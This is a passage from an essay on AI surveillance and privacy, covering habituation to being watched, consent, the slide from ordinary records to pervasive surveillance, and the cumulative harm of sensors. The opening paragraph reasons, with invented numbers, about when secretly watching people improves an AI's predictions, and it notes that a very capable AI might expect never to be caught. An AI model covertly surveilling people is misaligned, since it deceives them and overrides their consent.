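Discovery would harm an AI that watches people secretly. Most people who became cautious after the Snowden leaks had no reason to think that the NSA had looked at them in particular. If people discover that an AI is secretly watching some of them, it can therefore lose everyone else's trust too, and the ordinary records they leave online can become less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding improves the AI's predictions by 0.05 if it succeeds and worsens them by 0.20 if people find out. Hiding then improves predictions on average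 only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. This gives an AI that is bad at hiding a reason to be open, but a very capable one might expect never to be caught.

### Whether people get used to it

If people soon forget about a camera, an AI could record them openly and wait for them to behave naturally. There is some evidence for this. In the Swiss experiment, participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, more than the 0.17-point drop caused by an article about tracking. Preibusch's finding that people soon returned to their old habits is also consistent with this.

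The Swiss participants did not adapt in every way, though. They became less willing to answer personal questions as the weeks went by, and their willingness to search showed no clear trend. They also felt more watched towards the end. Each prompt covered a different topic, which may explain some of these changes.

People can get used to being watched in two ways. Maria might start singing in the kitchen again because she no longer thinks about the AI, or she might stay quiet and stop noticing that she gave up singing. Her behavior would stop changing in both cases, so both would look like a return to normal. Researchers could tell them apart by removing the cameras after a year. If Maria starts singing again only then, her behavior had not returned to normal, and the AI had been learning from altered behavior.

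If people do return to their old behavior, the harm described by the first account mostly disappears, and so does one reason for an AI to hide. The accounts based on domination and mental privacy are unaffected. A slave can get used to a kind master without becoming free, and someone can stop minding that a roommate reads their diary because they have given up on stopping it. But if people stop minding because they have thought it over and decided the benefits are worth it, that is closer to consent and answers much of the objection based on mental privacy. To tell resignation from considered acceptance, the AI would have to let people refuse and see whether they do.

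### From traces to surveillance

Defenders of closer watching can argue that it only extends what people already accept. Shops, banks and phone companies have kept records for decades, and an AI that adds a wristband or a microphone gathers somewhat more of the same. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove objected that Posner was calling for a massive program of surveillance covering nearly everything Americans say or do, whether or not anyone suspected them. Posner's supporters could ask at what point ordinary record-keeping became such a program.

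Surveillance varies by degree in scope, which is how much of a person's life it covers, and in continuity, which is how often it records. A loyalty card covers groceries, a bank account covers other purchases too, and a phone adds places and conversations. Records can be as infrequent as a weekly receipt or as frequent as a pulse reading every minute. No particular number of records turns limited record-keeping into pervasive surveillance.

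Purpose looks more like a difference in kind. Someone sends a letter to reach a friend, whereas a bedroom sensor records because somebody wants the data. But there are cases in between, such as a loyalty card that a shop offers partly to learn what its customers buy. Records can also change purpose later. In Müller's example, a phone company may keep a list of someone's calls to bill them, but needs permission for any other analysis. He quotes principles from a 1973 report to the US health secretary, under which nobody should keep a secret system of personal records or reuse information for a new purpose without the person's consent. By that standard, even old receipts can become surveillance if an AI uses them to model the customer.

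The ability to refuse also shrinks gradually, but it can disappear. People can pay cash, leave a phone at home or take off a watch, though each is less convenient. As long as some part of life goes unrecorded, Maria can save a difficult phone call or a private worry for it. The camera glasses recorded about 39% of the volunteer's waking hours, so most of them went unrecorded. Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left gaps that software could have closed, because its staff steamed open letters by hand. According to Müller, they checked all the mail arriving from the West but couldn't get through all the mail going out.

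Losing the last unrecorded hour is therefore much worse than losing the first. Suppose ten sensors each give Maria 3 units of benefit and do 1 unit of harm by reducing her privacy, but whichever is added last does a further 40 units of harm because it leaves her nowhere to be alone. The first nine together leave her better off by 18, but the tenth leaves her worse off by 38, for a total loss of 20. In practice the harm would probably rise steeply over the last few sensors instead of jumping at the end, but she could still be worse off overall even though almost every sensor was worth adding. Gradual losses of privacy can thus lead to a distinct harm, having nowhere to go unobserved, that no single sensor causes alone.

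Domination can also grow as data accumulates. A company can learn almost nothing that it could use against Maria from one purchase, but a model built from thousands of her purchases might show when she is tired enough to agree to a bad deal. She may never have agreed to give anyone that power, even if she agreed to every recording.

Asking for consent one sensor at a time does not solve this, because Maria may not know which sensor will be the last. Her employer, her landlord and the maker of her bed each know about their own devices, and a hidden device would make her count wrong. An AI that weighs each new observation separately would make the same mistake, because almost every observation does little harm on its own. It would be safer to decide in advance that some rooms and some hours will stay unrecorded, however useful the next sensor seems.
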